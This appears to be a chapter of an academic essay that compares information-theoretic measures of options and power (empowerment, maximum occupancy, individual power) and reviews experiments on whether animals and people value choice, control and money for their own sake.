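In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a theory of intelligent behaviour based on the paths open to a physical system. Their causal path entropy is the entropy of the system's whole path over a fixed period, given its present state. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) compares the idea to the treatment of a gas in physics, except that all available future paths, rather than all arrangements of the particles, are equally probable. A causal entropic force pushes the system in the direction that increases causal path entropy fastest. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The force moves the cart to keep the pole upright, the position that leaves the most options for what to do next.

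If all paths are equally probable, the dial has a path entropy of about 10 bits and the doors 1.6 bits, the same as their empowerment. The measures differ when chance is involved. If the dial moved at random whatever the agent did, its path entropy would still be 10 bits, but the agent's empowerment would be zero. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik's *Ranking Sets of Objects* lists several ways to interpret a set, including as options from which a person can choose and as outcomes among which she faces complete uncertainty. Path entropy doesn't distinguish between these two. The measures are still related. Kiefer cites a proof that a generalised form of empowerment, with actions only at the first step, corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing.

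Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the theory can't explain its own simpler demonstrations. He considers a system that moves by a fixed rule and also receives a random jolt at each step. The entropy of its path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. The rule shifts the possible next positions without spreading them out, so only the jolts add uncertainty. If each jolt is as uncertain as a coin toss, ten steps add 10 bits whether the pole starts upright or almost flat. The entropy is then the same for every starting state, so the force is zero.

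Kappen also considers possible replies to his objection. Path entropy grows without limit as the time steps get shorter. Measuring it relative to a reference motion would solve that problem, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Absorbing walls would make some states different from others, but the walls in their examples are elastic. He concedes that hidden variables might account for the demonstrations of tool use and social cooperation, but not for the balancing pole or the particle in a box. His argument doesn't apply where some states have more branches than others, as in our two rooms. But it does mean that a general preference for open paths won't balance a pole unless something makes the number of paths depend on the pole's position.

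Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents want to use their paths, as well as have them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

V(s) = average of Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where H(A | sₜ) is the unpredictability of the agent's own action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the unpredictability of the next state once the agent has acted. The weight α is positive, and β is zero or positive.

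Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about the result that remains after we know the action, whereas this formula adds it if β is above zero. When β is zero, the formula counts actions regardless of their results. For example, a remote control with a hundred buttons would score 6.6 bits a press even if the television were unplugged.

The principle gives an agent a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has no more actions to vary. Say the agent would starve after turning the dial ten times, while food and water in the other room would let it live indefinitely, with three choices at each step. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent with a γ of 0.9 values the dial at 65 bits and the doors at 16. With a γ of 0.99, it values them at 95 and 158, so it goes to the doors. An agent that seeks empowerment would also leave the dial if its horizon were long enough to include starvation.

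Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. An agent that maximised occupancy went into all four rooms, and it visited every location unless the food provided little energy. When its energy ran low, it went straight to the food. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers had added some randomness to its actions. An agent moving entirely at random soon starved.

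They also tried an agent that always moved to the accessible state with the highest five-step empowerment. It stayed in the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places, and left only to get food when it needed energy. It never toured the rest of the arena, because it chose states by how many places it could reach from them, and going to one of those places would usually have reduced that number. With a different horizon, it might have stayed in a different spot, but for the same reason.

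The comparison does not show that variety is the better goal. When the researchers made movement in one room random, agents with a higher β spent more time there, although far-sighted agents were less attracted to it. In another simulation, an agent with equal weights on α and β left a fence open almost all the time, letting a pet wander, whereas an agent with a β of zero left it open about half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the agent benefits from the pet's unpredictability, not its freedom, so a ball rolling at random would benefit it just as much.

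### The ability to attain a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals into the measure directly. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person has food. Her capability for a goal is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average capability at the next step, or zero if nothing more can happen. Individual power combines her capabilities C for all the goals g on a list:

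I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

Someone who can attain k goals with certainty has log2 k bits of individual power. If food, water and the exit are the only goals, the three doors provide about 1.6 bits, ignoring the delay. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

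One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms is neutrality between goals, so food counts for no more than setting 417 if both are on the list of goals. If the list contains only food, water and the exit, the sum for the dial is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. To prevent this, they require every state to belong to at least one goal. A single goal that covers all 1,000 settings meets this requirement and gives the dial 0 bits, but 1,000 goals with one setting each also meet it and give the dial about 10 bits, so whoever writes the list still has to decide which differences between states matter.

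Individual power also uses a model of how people behave, whereas POWER, in its basic form, assumes that the agent does whatever is best for each goal. Suppose that every setting of the dial is a goal after all, but the person makes mistakes and is only twenty times as likely to choose the action she needs as any particular wrong one. She succeeds 91% of the time with three doors, but only 2% of the time with 1,000 settings. If ζ is 2 and each result is a separate goal, her individual power is 1.3 bits with the doors and −1.4 bits with the dial. It is highest with 19 options. Empowerment doesn't account for these mistakes because its channel starts with the action, and she makes the mistakes earlier, when she chooses it.

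### Why high empowerment guarantees no goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect empowerment with the attainment of goals in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine an observer who knows that a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and who watches everything that happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns about her goal. They prove that

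B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Directed information here is measured for her actual behaviour, so, like effective empowerment, it can't exceed the capacity. Her goal can affect events only through her actions, so events can't contain more information about the goal than her actions convey.

The floor B comes from the attainment of goals. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer who sees someone leave by the food door can guess that she wanted food. A standard result, Fano's inequality, converts the reliability of such guesses into bits:

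B = log2 N − h(e) − e log2(N − 1).

Here e is 1 minus the average of C^ζ over the goals, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. B is zero if e is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing. The formula applies only if no course of events satisfies two goals. With three perfectly reliable doors, B is 1.6 bits, equal to the empowerment. If each door led to the right place only 90% of the time and ζ were 1, B would be about 1 bit.

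The floor B rises with individual power, but individual power itself can exceed empowerment. For example, if a lamp has two buttons that each work 90% of the time, and the goals are "on" and "off", then with ζ = 1 individual power is log2 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Empowerment and B are both 0.53 bits.

The chain means that people who can reliably reach many different goals must have a lot of empowerment. But people with a lot of empowerment may be unable to reach their goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with an assistant that controls what a person's actions do. She has four possible goals and three steps. The assistant can give her a board of seven switches and block all four goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The assistant can instead freeze the board and let her reach the goals. She can then go to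 any one of the four at any of the three steps, or not go at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, with which she could attain nothing she wanted. The result also holds under the original definition, which uses only the final state instead of whole histories and gives 6 bits for the board and 2.3 bits for the goals. The gap grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

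Their other counterexample concerns goal revelation. A person has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. Otherwise, she ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal on average. If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what she wants, and B falls from 0.53 bits to zero. This assumes that she carries on as before, whereas a real person who kept getting the wrong result would soon try something else.

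Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. Chance alone would produce agreement in only about 2%, though they liken the result to a coin flip. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So empowerment is a fairly good guide to goal revelation when people might want any of the outcomes, but a very poor one when most of the outcomes are like the settings of the dial.

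### Matching measures to claims

These measures suit different claims about why agents seek options, and the two rooms help to separate the claims.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Room with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent likes having options, whatever their use | Empowerment | Dial |
| The agent likes doing many different things | Maximum occupancy | Dial, unless a far-sighted agent would starve there |
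| The agent is keeping options because it doesn't know what it will want | Kreps's value of a menu, or POWER averaged over the goals it may come to have | Doors |
| Agents with different goals would all benefit from the same position | POWER averaged over those agents' goals | Doors, if their goals concern food, water and the exit |
| A person can get what she may want | Individual power | Doors, if the list treats the dial's settings as one goal |

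If a creature gives something up to enter the room with the dial, that is good evidence of an option drive in the strict sense, provided the creature isn't just curious about the light. A creature that ignores the dial could still have an option drive, if its senses or its evolution limit the drive to things that usually matter. Such a creature would prefer the doors, and so would one that is unsure what it will want. As with the nurse's trust, the two would behave differently only once they knew everything they would want.

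## Evidence that people and animals value choice and control

Most experiments on choice use a simpler version of the two rooms. A person or an animal picks between a situation with several options and one with a single option, and the experimenter tries to make the rewards equal. If the subject still picks the situation with several options, something other than the reward must explain it. Other differences are hard to remove, because having several options usually also means more variety, more information and more chances to correct a mistake.

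### Free and forced choice in animals

In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) found that pigeons preferred having two keys that could produce food to having only one. Each pigeon first faced two white keys. Pecking one of them led, after an unpredictable wait, to two lit keys, either of which produced food once a fixed time had passed. Pecking the other led to a single lit key, which produced food on the same terms. Catania measured preference by the share of pecks that each pigeon gave to each white key.

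Catania also found that pigeons preferred a second stage in which working and dead keys had different colours to one in which they looked the same. Pigeons evidently like information, and a comparison between two keys and one can easily include a difference in information. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, removed this difference by lighting four keys in both second stages. In the free-choice stage, three keys were green and produced food, while the fourth was red and never did. In the forced-choice stage, one key was green and three were red. Both displays therefore had four keys, two colours and an entropy of 0.81 bits. The pigeons still preferred the stage with three green keys. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, found that the preference depended on having separate keys, not just a larger area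 to peck.

Catania and Sagvolden suggested two origins for the preference. A pigeon could learn it from experience, because its favourite key may change from moment to moment and is more likely to work when three keys work than when only one does. Alternatively, natural selection may have favoured animals that prefer free choice. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and neither requires a pigeon to value an option it never uses.

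The preference for choice is also rather fragile. In *Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013), hens preferred two keys to one, as Catania's pigeons had. Goldsmith then changed the first stage so that the hens would enter both second stages equally often, and in a third experiment she also shortened the wait. The preference was weaker both times. Pigeons that have had only one of the arrangements for a while also soon shift towards the other, so novelty may account for part of the effect.

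Voss and Homzie (1970) reported that rats preferred a maze branch with two routes to the food over a branch with one. In *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) gave capuchin and rhesus monkeys sets of computer tasks. Before each set, a monkey picked one of two icons, which determined whether it or the computer would choose the order of the tasks. The tasks were the same either way. The monkeys came to prefer choosing when the computer would otherwise have used a random order. Because a monkey might simply want to do its favourite task first, the researchers also had the computer use orders that the monkey had chosen earlier. Only some of the monkeys then still preferred to choose, and their preference was weaker. The others seem to have liked choosing mostly because it gave them the order they wanted.

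### Losing control

Other psychologists studied animals that had no control over what happened to them. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks by pressing a panel, but the other had no way to stop them. They later put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had previously had control escaped, but most of the others did not. Since both groups had received the same shocks, the difference must have come from the lack of control. Seligman and Maier called this effect learned helplessness, because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference.

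In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their earlier account. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn that they have control. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews the brain research that supports this. The dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem, helps to produce the stress response whether or not the animal has control. If the animal does have control, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, detects this and inhibits the brainstem cells. Experience of control strengthens the pathway between them, and the animal then copes better with later stress. In a similar experiment on people, those who could escape shocks later lost their fear of a warning signal faster than those who had received as many shocks but could not escape.

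These results suggest that mammals can detect whether they have control, which any agent with a drive for control would need to do. However, an animal that wanted only to avoid pain would need this ability just as much, because it would otherwise waste effort on shocks it couldn't stop. The experiments also measure how animals behave after having control, not whether they would give anything up to get it.

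If anything, the revised theory fits a general option drive slightly less well than the original did. We might expect an animal with a strong inborn drive for control to keep testing its surroundings until it learned that this was pointless, but Maier and Seligman now think that animals become passive without learning this. A defender of the drive could reply, as White did about effectance, that it gives way to more urgent needs, and pain is urgent. Studies that use treats rather than pain avoid this difficulty. Ly and colleagues cite studies in which young monkeys that could control the delivery of treats later coped more actively with stress than monkeys that received treats regardless of what they did. These studies also show a benefit of having had control, but they don't test whether monkeys seek it.

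### What people give up in order to choose

In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) gave people a two-stage task much like the one Catania gave his pigeons. Participants first picked either a "free" option, which let them choose between two pictures, or a "forced" option, which made them select a picture the computer had marked. Each picture paid money with a fixed probability, which participants could learn in a training phase.

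In the first experiment, with 58 people, the better of the two free pictures paid as often as the forced picture. Participants picked the free option 64% of the time on average, and the rate was similar whether the forced picture and the better free one paid half the time (65%), three-quarters of the time (62%) or always (66%).

The last of these conditions is the most informative. One free picture always paid and the other never did, so compared with the forced option, the free option added only the chance of a mistake. Participants won on 98.9% of free trials and 100% of forced ones. Curiosity can't easily explain why they still preferred the free option, because by then they had learned what every picture did. People's tendency to value something more after choosing it doesn't easily explain the preference either, because this happens mainly when the alternatives are close in value, and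 these two pictures were not.

Munuera and colleagues then measured how much reward people would give up for the free option. For another 36 participants, the better free picture gave a reward 75% of the time, while the forced picture gave one 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. As the forced picture's rate rose, the share of free choices fell from 68% to 49% and then to 39%. The researchers estimated that the average participant would be indifferent if the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the better free picture. Even at 95%, all but four participants sometimes picked the free option. Occasional carelessness could explain some of those choices, but not the preference for the free option when the odds were equal.

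The researchers could reproduce many participants' behaviour in their computer models only by assuming that these participants overvalued money won through a free choice. This overvaluing could be how a liking for choice works. It could also create that liking, if people learn more from good results they have chosen and so come to think that choosing leads to better results.

Economists have found a similar willingness to pay. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked people on what terms they would hand a decision over to a partner. They then converted the prospects of keeping the decision and of handing it over into ordinary lotteries, and asked the same people how much each lottery was worth to them. Most people had kept the decision even when they valued the lottery from handing it over more highly. The comparison accounts for people's attitudes to risk, but they may have disliked depending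 on someone else more than they liked deciding.

In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), people chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of the odds justified, and gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to do so. Because the researchers asked for these estimates separately, overconfidence alone doesn't explain the result. Pride might explain it, since betting on a partner means admitting that the partner is more likely to be right.

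Shin and Ariely (2004) came closer to testing whether people will give up money to keep an option they know to be useless. Their participants earned money by clicking inside one of three virtual rooms, and had to use a click to change rooms. If a room's door disappeared when players stayed away too long, they kept going back to save it, although this lowered their earnings. They did so even after the researchers had told them what the rooms paid. In the last experiment, players still tried to save doors that they could have brought back later, even though losing one of these doors reduced their flexibility very little. A general drive for options explains this result less well than the earlier ones. Shin and Ariely concluded that people keep options open more because they dislike seeing them disappear, a form of loss aversion, than because they value flexibility. If so, we would expect the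 same people to make much less effort to gain a new door than to keep an old one.

Brain research suggests that people find the prospect of choosing attractive, but it doesn't show whether they value choice for itself or because they have learned that choosing usually leads to better results. Ly and colleagues describe experiments by Leotti and Delgado in which people saw a signal that either they or a computer was about to make a choice. The striatum, a region that also responds to expected rewards, was more active before people chose for themselves, even when they could only lose money.

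### Rooms where the machines differ

All these experiments compare having a choice with having none. But a person can also have a choice that makes no difference, as the nurse would if she could pick between two identical savings accounts. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) uses a gambling game to separate having a choice from having one that makes a difference. It is also one of the few experiments where we can apply the empowerment formula directly.

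Twenty-four students played four slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Two gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. The other two gave blue and red tokens at the same rates. In each round, a student picked a room containing two of the machines and played six times there. In some rooms the machines were identical, so it made no difference which one the student used. In other rooms they were different, so the student could decide whether green or blue tokens would be common.

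Mistry and Liljeholm measured this difference with instrumental divergence, the mutual information between machine and token when a student uses both machines equally. It is zero for two identical machines. For the two different machines, the token's colour has an entropy of 1.58 bits, of which 0.88 bits remain once we know the machine, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. Equal use also maximizes the mutual information here, because the two machines mirror each other, so the room's one-step empowerment is 0.7 bits if the sensor reports the token's colour.

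In the main comparison, green and blue tokens were both worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid $1.70 a play on average. The students preferred the rooms with different machines, and the effect was large, about one standard deviation above chance.

The students may have had a practical reason for this preference. The tokens' values changed every four rounds on average, always after the students had picked a room. A student with two different machines could then switch to the better one, but a student with two identical machines might be stuck with the worse kind. Kreps's model of a person who is unsure of her future tastes predicts the same preference. Mistry and Liljeholm included the changes to imitate how people's wants change, and they acknowledge that the preference might be weaker or absent if the values stayed fixed.

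The students played for imaginary money, and in some rounds the tokens had unequal values. According to Mistry and Liljeholm, a room with two identical machines could be worth $2.30 a play in these rounds, while a room with different machines was worth $1.95. The students' choices didn't differ significantly from chance, which the researchers take as a sign that some students gave up money for control. But $1.95 is the average of a machine that paid $2.30 and one that paid $1.60. A student who played only the better machine would also have made $2.30 a play, and so given up nothing.

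A second experiment, with 24 other students, tested whether the students just liked seeing more colours. One of the two rooms was now always on "auto-play", in which the computer used both machines in turn. On auto-play, the room with different machines would show just as many colours, but the student would have no control over them. Students preferred the room with different machines only if they could play in it themselves. They also preferred playing to watching more strongly when both rooms had different machines than when both had identical ones. These effects were smaller than the one in the first experiment, and the test would be worth repeating with more people. The results suggest that variety alone doesn't explain the preference, and that a choice is more attractive when it affects the outcome. They don't rule out the practical reason, because a computer that alternates between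 machines can't take advantage of a change in the values.

### A game of making things

In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combine them two at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. Combining elements doesn't use them up, and players receive no reward. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed almost 4.7 million combinations tried by 29,493 players. The average player made 158 attempts and had 51 of the game's 720 elements by the end.

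Brändle and colleagues asked whether players try to make elements that will lead to many others. A player who combines life with clay gets a human, which can lead to 83 further elements. Combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. The researchers define an element's empowerment as the number of elements it can lead to. This measure only loosely resembles the one defined in 2005. It counts the possible products of a single element rather than the distinguishable results of the player's next n actions, and it doesn't take a logarithm.

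Players don't know the rules of the game in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to guess, from the meanings of words, how likely a combination was to work and what it would produce. The empowerment score of a combination was the probability that it would work, multiplied by the number of elements that its likely products could lead to. A competing score for uncertainty favoured elements the player had seldom used.

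To test how well the scores predicted behaviour, the researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22, so an extra unit of empowerment multiplied the odds that a player would choose a combination by about 1.46, and an extra unit of uncertainty by about 1.25.

But a player who wanted only to find something new would also tend to choose combinations with high empowerment scores, because only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work and the rest have no empowerment. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, matching each successful choice with a random successful combination and each failure with a random failure. The weight of empowerment fell to 0.08, which multiplies the odds by only 1.08. This weight is not fully comparable with the original one, because the matched analysis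 used the game's real rules instead of the networks' predictions. In another analysis, which used the predictions and allowed for the predicted chance of success, the weight was 0.12. So players seem to care what an element leads to, but much of the original effect came from their wish to make something at all.

Other results support this, though they don't establish why players behave this way. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others, and more likely to keep playing after making such an element. Recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to finish on a success. Players also strongly tended to reuse whatever they had just used, but the effect of empowerment remained when the researchers controlled for this.

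The researchers also made two simplified versions of the game with the same rules. One, with 97 participants, kept the familiar names and pictures. The other, with 98, used scrambled pictures and invented words such as "Vode" and "Nank". Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 with the familiar names and −0.05 without them, while uncertainty had a weight of 0.09 in both. The structure of the game is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect by itself. Players must have used what they know about the world to predict which elements would be fruitful.

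However, a player with an ordinary goal would also need to predict what an element makes possible. Someone who wants to collect as many elements as possible should make a human before an alien, because a human can be used to make 83 more. Brändle and colleagues' simulations support this, since a program that followed empowerment scores based on the real rules collected elements faster than people did. The experiment therefore shows that players look ahead to what an element makes possible, but it can't show that they value those possibilities for their own sake.

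Brändle and colleagues point out further limits. Players may set themselves goals, such as making chicken soup, or try to learn how the game works, and either would affect which elements they make. The model doesn't learn during the game, as players surely do. One person designed all the combinations, although other participants largely shared the resulting intuitions. The players of the simplified versions earned money for new elements, so the results with invented words don't show what unpaid players would have done.

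### When choice loses its appeal

Not everyone likes choosing. Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Choice versus no choice*, reviewed experiments from behavioural journals, about half of them in schools, where a typical choice was between five snacks. Of the 131 participants whose preferences the experimenters had measured, 103 preferred to choose, 8 preferred not to and 20 had no preference. The preference changed in 14 of the 18 experiments that tracked it over time. In several of these, the experimenters changed it deliberately, by giving better or quicker rewards when participants did not choose, or by making participants work harder for a choice. The theory of learned habits would predict these changes, but they don't prove that the original preference was learned, since experience can also change unlearned preferences. Animals can learn to avoid even food if it makes them ill.

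Having too many options can put people off choosing, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting stall in a shop with either 6 or 24 jams. Of the customers who stopped, 30% bought jam when there were 6 kinds and only 3% when there were 24. Choice overload would be evidence against a drive that always favours more options, but the effect isn't reliable. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload does occur under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. In animals, Englund and Beran (2022) reported no choice overload in rhesus macaques and capuchins.

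Choice overload is compatible with a drive for options if the effort of choosing can outweigh the value of having more options. Similarly, a person can be hungry and still decide that a meal is too much trouble to cook. The formula for empowerment suggests that effort should outweigh value when there are already many options, because empowerment grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from 6 jams to 24 adds 2 bits, as much as going from 1 jam to 4, but it gives the customer 18 more jams to compare instead of 3.

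Options can also be a temptation. The abstract of *Escape from freedom*, reproduced on the website Behaviorist Book Club, describes an experiment in which pigeons could enter either a stage that offered only a delayed four-second meal or one that also offered a shorter meal immediately. The experimenters shortened the immediate meal until the pigeons took the delayed one in both stages. The pigeons still preferred the stage without the choice. They may have been avoiding a mistake, as people do when they keep no chocolate in the house. Empowerment, by contrast, cannot fall when an agent gains an action, because the agent can leave it unused.

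In Munuera and colleagues' experiments, preference for choice depended partly on attitudes to risk. About 28% of participants seem to have judged the free option by its worst possible result, and this group liked choice less as the risk grew. In a third experiment, the researchers weakened the link between participants' selections and their outcomes. Participants were then less inclined to pick the free option after a forced trial. After a free trial, they were still very willing to choose freely again, but they repeated the same selection whether or not it had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to make up for lost control. It might equally be a habit that people fall into when they can learn nothing useful from the results.

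*Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) tested whether the appearance of control is enough to motivate people. Students fought aliens with weapons that they charged by pressing a key as fast as they could. Some weapons needed 11 to 20 presses and others 21 to 30, and the students had to discover which were which. Sometimes they could choose between an easy weapon and a hard one, which gave them real control over their effort. At other times both weapons were of the same kind. This empty choice did not reliably increase their motivation when effort was involved, but it did once the students had learned to associate it with real choices. This is some evidence that the appeal of choice is partly learned, because the empty choice seems to have become attractive through its association with useful ones.

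People are sometimes less willing to work when they have more freedom. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic control impact motivation and outcome sensitivity*, Mehta, Butler and colleagues (2024) asked people how hard they would work at pressing keys to win rewards or avoid losses. In one condition, participants accepted or refused a stated amount of work. In the other, they decided for themselves how much to do. Both groups, 181 people tested in person and 258 tested online, were more willing to work when someone else had set the amount. However, the researchers didn't ask which arrangement participants preferred, and people may well enjoy setting their own workload because they can make it light.

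### Choice, control or empowerment

We can find out which of these the experiments support by calculating the empowerment of each arrangement that the subjects compared. The table does this for a single action, first with a sensor that detects only food or money, and then with one that also detects the other differences the subject could see.

| Comparison, with the preferred arrangement first | Food or money only | With other visible differences |
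|---|---|---|
| Catania and Sagvolden: three working keys or one, out of four | 1 bit or 1 bit | 2 bits or 2 bits (which key it pecked) |
| Munuera and colleagues: free or forced, best pictures always pay | 1 bit or 0 bits | 1 bit or 0 bits (which picture) |
| Munuera and colleagues: free or forced, all pictures pay half the time | 0 bits or 0 bits | 1 bit or 0 bits (which picture) |
| Mistry and Liljeholm: different or identical machines, equal pay | 0 bits or 0 bits | 0.7 bits or 0 bits (colour of the token) |

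Empowerment over food or money explains only one of the four preferences. It also predicts that Munuera and colleagues' participants should have liked the free option more when their choice decided whether they won than when it had no effect on their chances, but the figures were nearly the same, at 66% and 65%. With the wider sensor, empowerment explains all the results for people, because it also counts control over things of no consequence, such as which picture a person selects. The room with the dial offers this same kind of control, so these results are some evidence for an option drive in the strict sense.

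The pigeons don't fit either column. A pigeon with one working key can bring about food or no food, just as it can with three. Empowerment would predict the pigeons' preference if the sensor recorded which key produced food but treated all failures as the same, because the pigeon would then have 2 bits with three working keys and 1 bit with one. But if we can choose the sensor after seeing the results, empowerment can explain almost any preference. Counting the options that lead to something good predicts the pigeons' preference without this adjustment. So does a measure like individual power, which is based on how likely an agent is to reach its goal when it sometimes makes mistakes.

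The evidence for a preference for choice is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a preference for empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. The evidence for a preference for control falls between the two. People care less about a choice when it has no visible effect, but they don't seem to care much more when it decides their winnings.

Reasoning about future needs can't fully explain the preference for choice either. When rewards were guaranteed in Munuera and colleagues' experiment, participants knew which picture they wanted and could get the same money without choosing, but on average they still preferred to choose. Either they like choice for its own sake or they have learned to like it because it is usually useful outside the laboratory.

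Studies of children could help separate these explanations. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) found that children playing the alchemy game relied less on empowerment than adults did and more on uncertainty, and that the difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment suggested that the children were using a different strategy, and did not just have different ideas about what combines with what. We would expect this if people gradually learn to look for fruitful options, or become better at planning. But an inborn drive could also appear late, and it might not show in a game that requires a child to think several steps ahead. The choice between two pictures and one requires no such planning, so a preference for two pictures in very young children would be better evidence for an inborn drive.

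## Whether one drive explains the pursuit of money, status and power

Many people will give up a little money to choose for themselves, even when the choice brings them nothing else. Klyubin and colleagues had something larger in mind when they put money, rank and control under one heading. As an account of human motives, their idea amounts to this argument:

1. Money, status and power over others each widen what their holder can do.
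2. People value being able to do more for its own sake.
3. So people seek money, status and power because these widen what they can do.

The first premise is usually true, and the experiments on choice give the second some support, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A man who loves walking may walk to work only because the buses are on strike. The argument also needs the premise that people pursue these goods because they love options, and that this love is strong enough to explain their effort.

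If people want money, status and power for the options they bring, we can test two predictions. People should lose interest in any of these goods that brings no options. They should also accept one good in place of another, since options that come from a title are as good as options that come from a salary.

### Money

To predict how an option drive would respond to money, we have to assume something about how wealth affects what a person can do. Suppose the number N of distinguishable outcomes she can bring about grows as a power of her wealth w:

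N = c × w^k,

where c and k are positive constants. If she can bring about each outcome reliably, her empowerment is

E = log2 N = log2 c + k log2 w.

Each doubling of her wealth then adds k bits, however rich she already is. If k is 1, the nurse gains one bit when her savings go from $1,000 to $2,000, but a millionaire needs another million dollars to gain as much. An extra $1,000 would give the millionaire only 0.0014 bits. The drive therefore weakens as a person gets richer, but it never stops.

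The value of k depends on what money buys. If each dollar bought one step on the open grid, the number of reachable cells would grow roughly as the square of her wealth, so k would be close to 2. Going from 100 steps to 200 would add 1.99 bits.

The formula also predicts caution. Suppose the nurse has $10,000 and someone offers to toss a coin with her for $5,000. If k is 1, she would gain 0.58 bits by winning and lose 1 bit by losing, an average loss of 0.21 bits. She would accept a coin toss that could halve her wealth only if winning at least doubled it. Double or nothing on all her savings is worse than the $5,000 bet, because winning adds only one bit and losing leaves her with only the options of a penniless person.

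This illustration depends on an assumption, and a different assumption gives different behaviour. Suppose she can choose which of two charities receives each dollar, and can tell all the resulting patterns apart. With w dollars she can bring about 2^w patterns, which is w bits of empowerment. Each dollar then adds one bit, so she has no reason to refuse a fair bet. We would need to know what she can do and perceive before we could say which curve describes her.

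Even a logarithmic curve would not be evidence of an option drive. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained people's reluctance to gamble by supposing that their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. His explanation requires only that an extra coin benefits a poor person more than a rich person.

An option drive can be only one of several motives in how people deal with money, because most people at least occasionally buy things that leave them with fewer options. A nurse who pays for an expensive dinner, for example, has fewer options afterward than she had before. Someone with only an option drive would buy tools, training and medicine, but never the dinner.

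In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues studied people who earn more than they can use. Participants could listen to pleasant music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. Afterwards they could eat the chocolates but not take any away. When chocolates were easy to earn, people earned more than they could eat. They did about the same amount of work whether the earning rate was high or low, as though they stopped when they were tired rather than when they had enough. Prompting them to think about the consequences of their earnings disrupted this pattern and made them happier.

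A drive for options doesn't explain why people earned more chocolates than they could eat, because a sixth chocolate adds no options for someone who can eat at most five. A habit of working for rewards is a better explanation. Unlike these chocolates, money can be kept for later, so the experiment doesn't explain why people save. But it does mean that earning more than one needs isn't in itself evidence of a love of options.

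The psychologists Lea and Webley compared two theories of why people want money in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006). The tool theory is that people want money for what they can get with it. The drug theory is that money acts somewhat like a drug, stimulating instincts that evolved for other purposes without providing the benefits that made those instincts useful. Lea and Webley suggested that these are instincts for trading and for playing with objects. They concluded that the tool theory leaves some behaviour unexplained and that adding the drug theory explains the rest.

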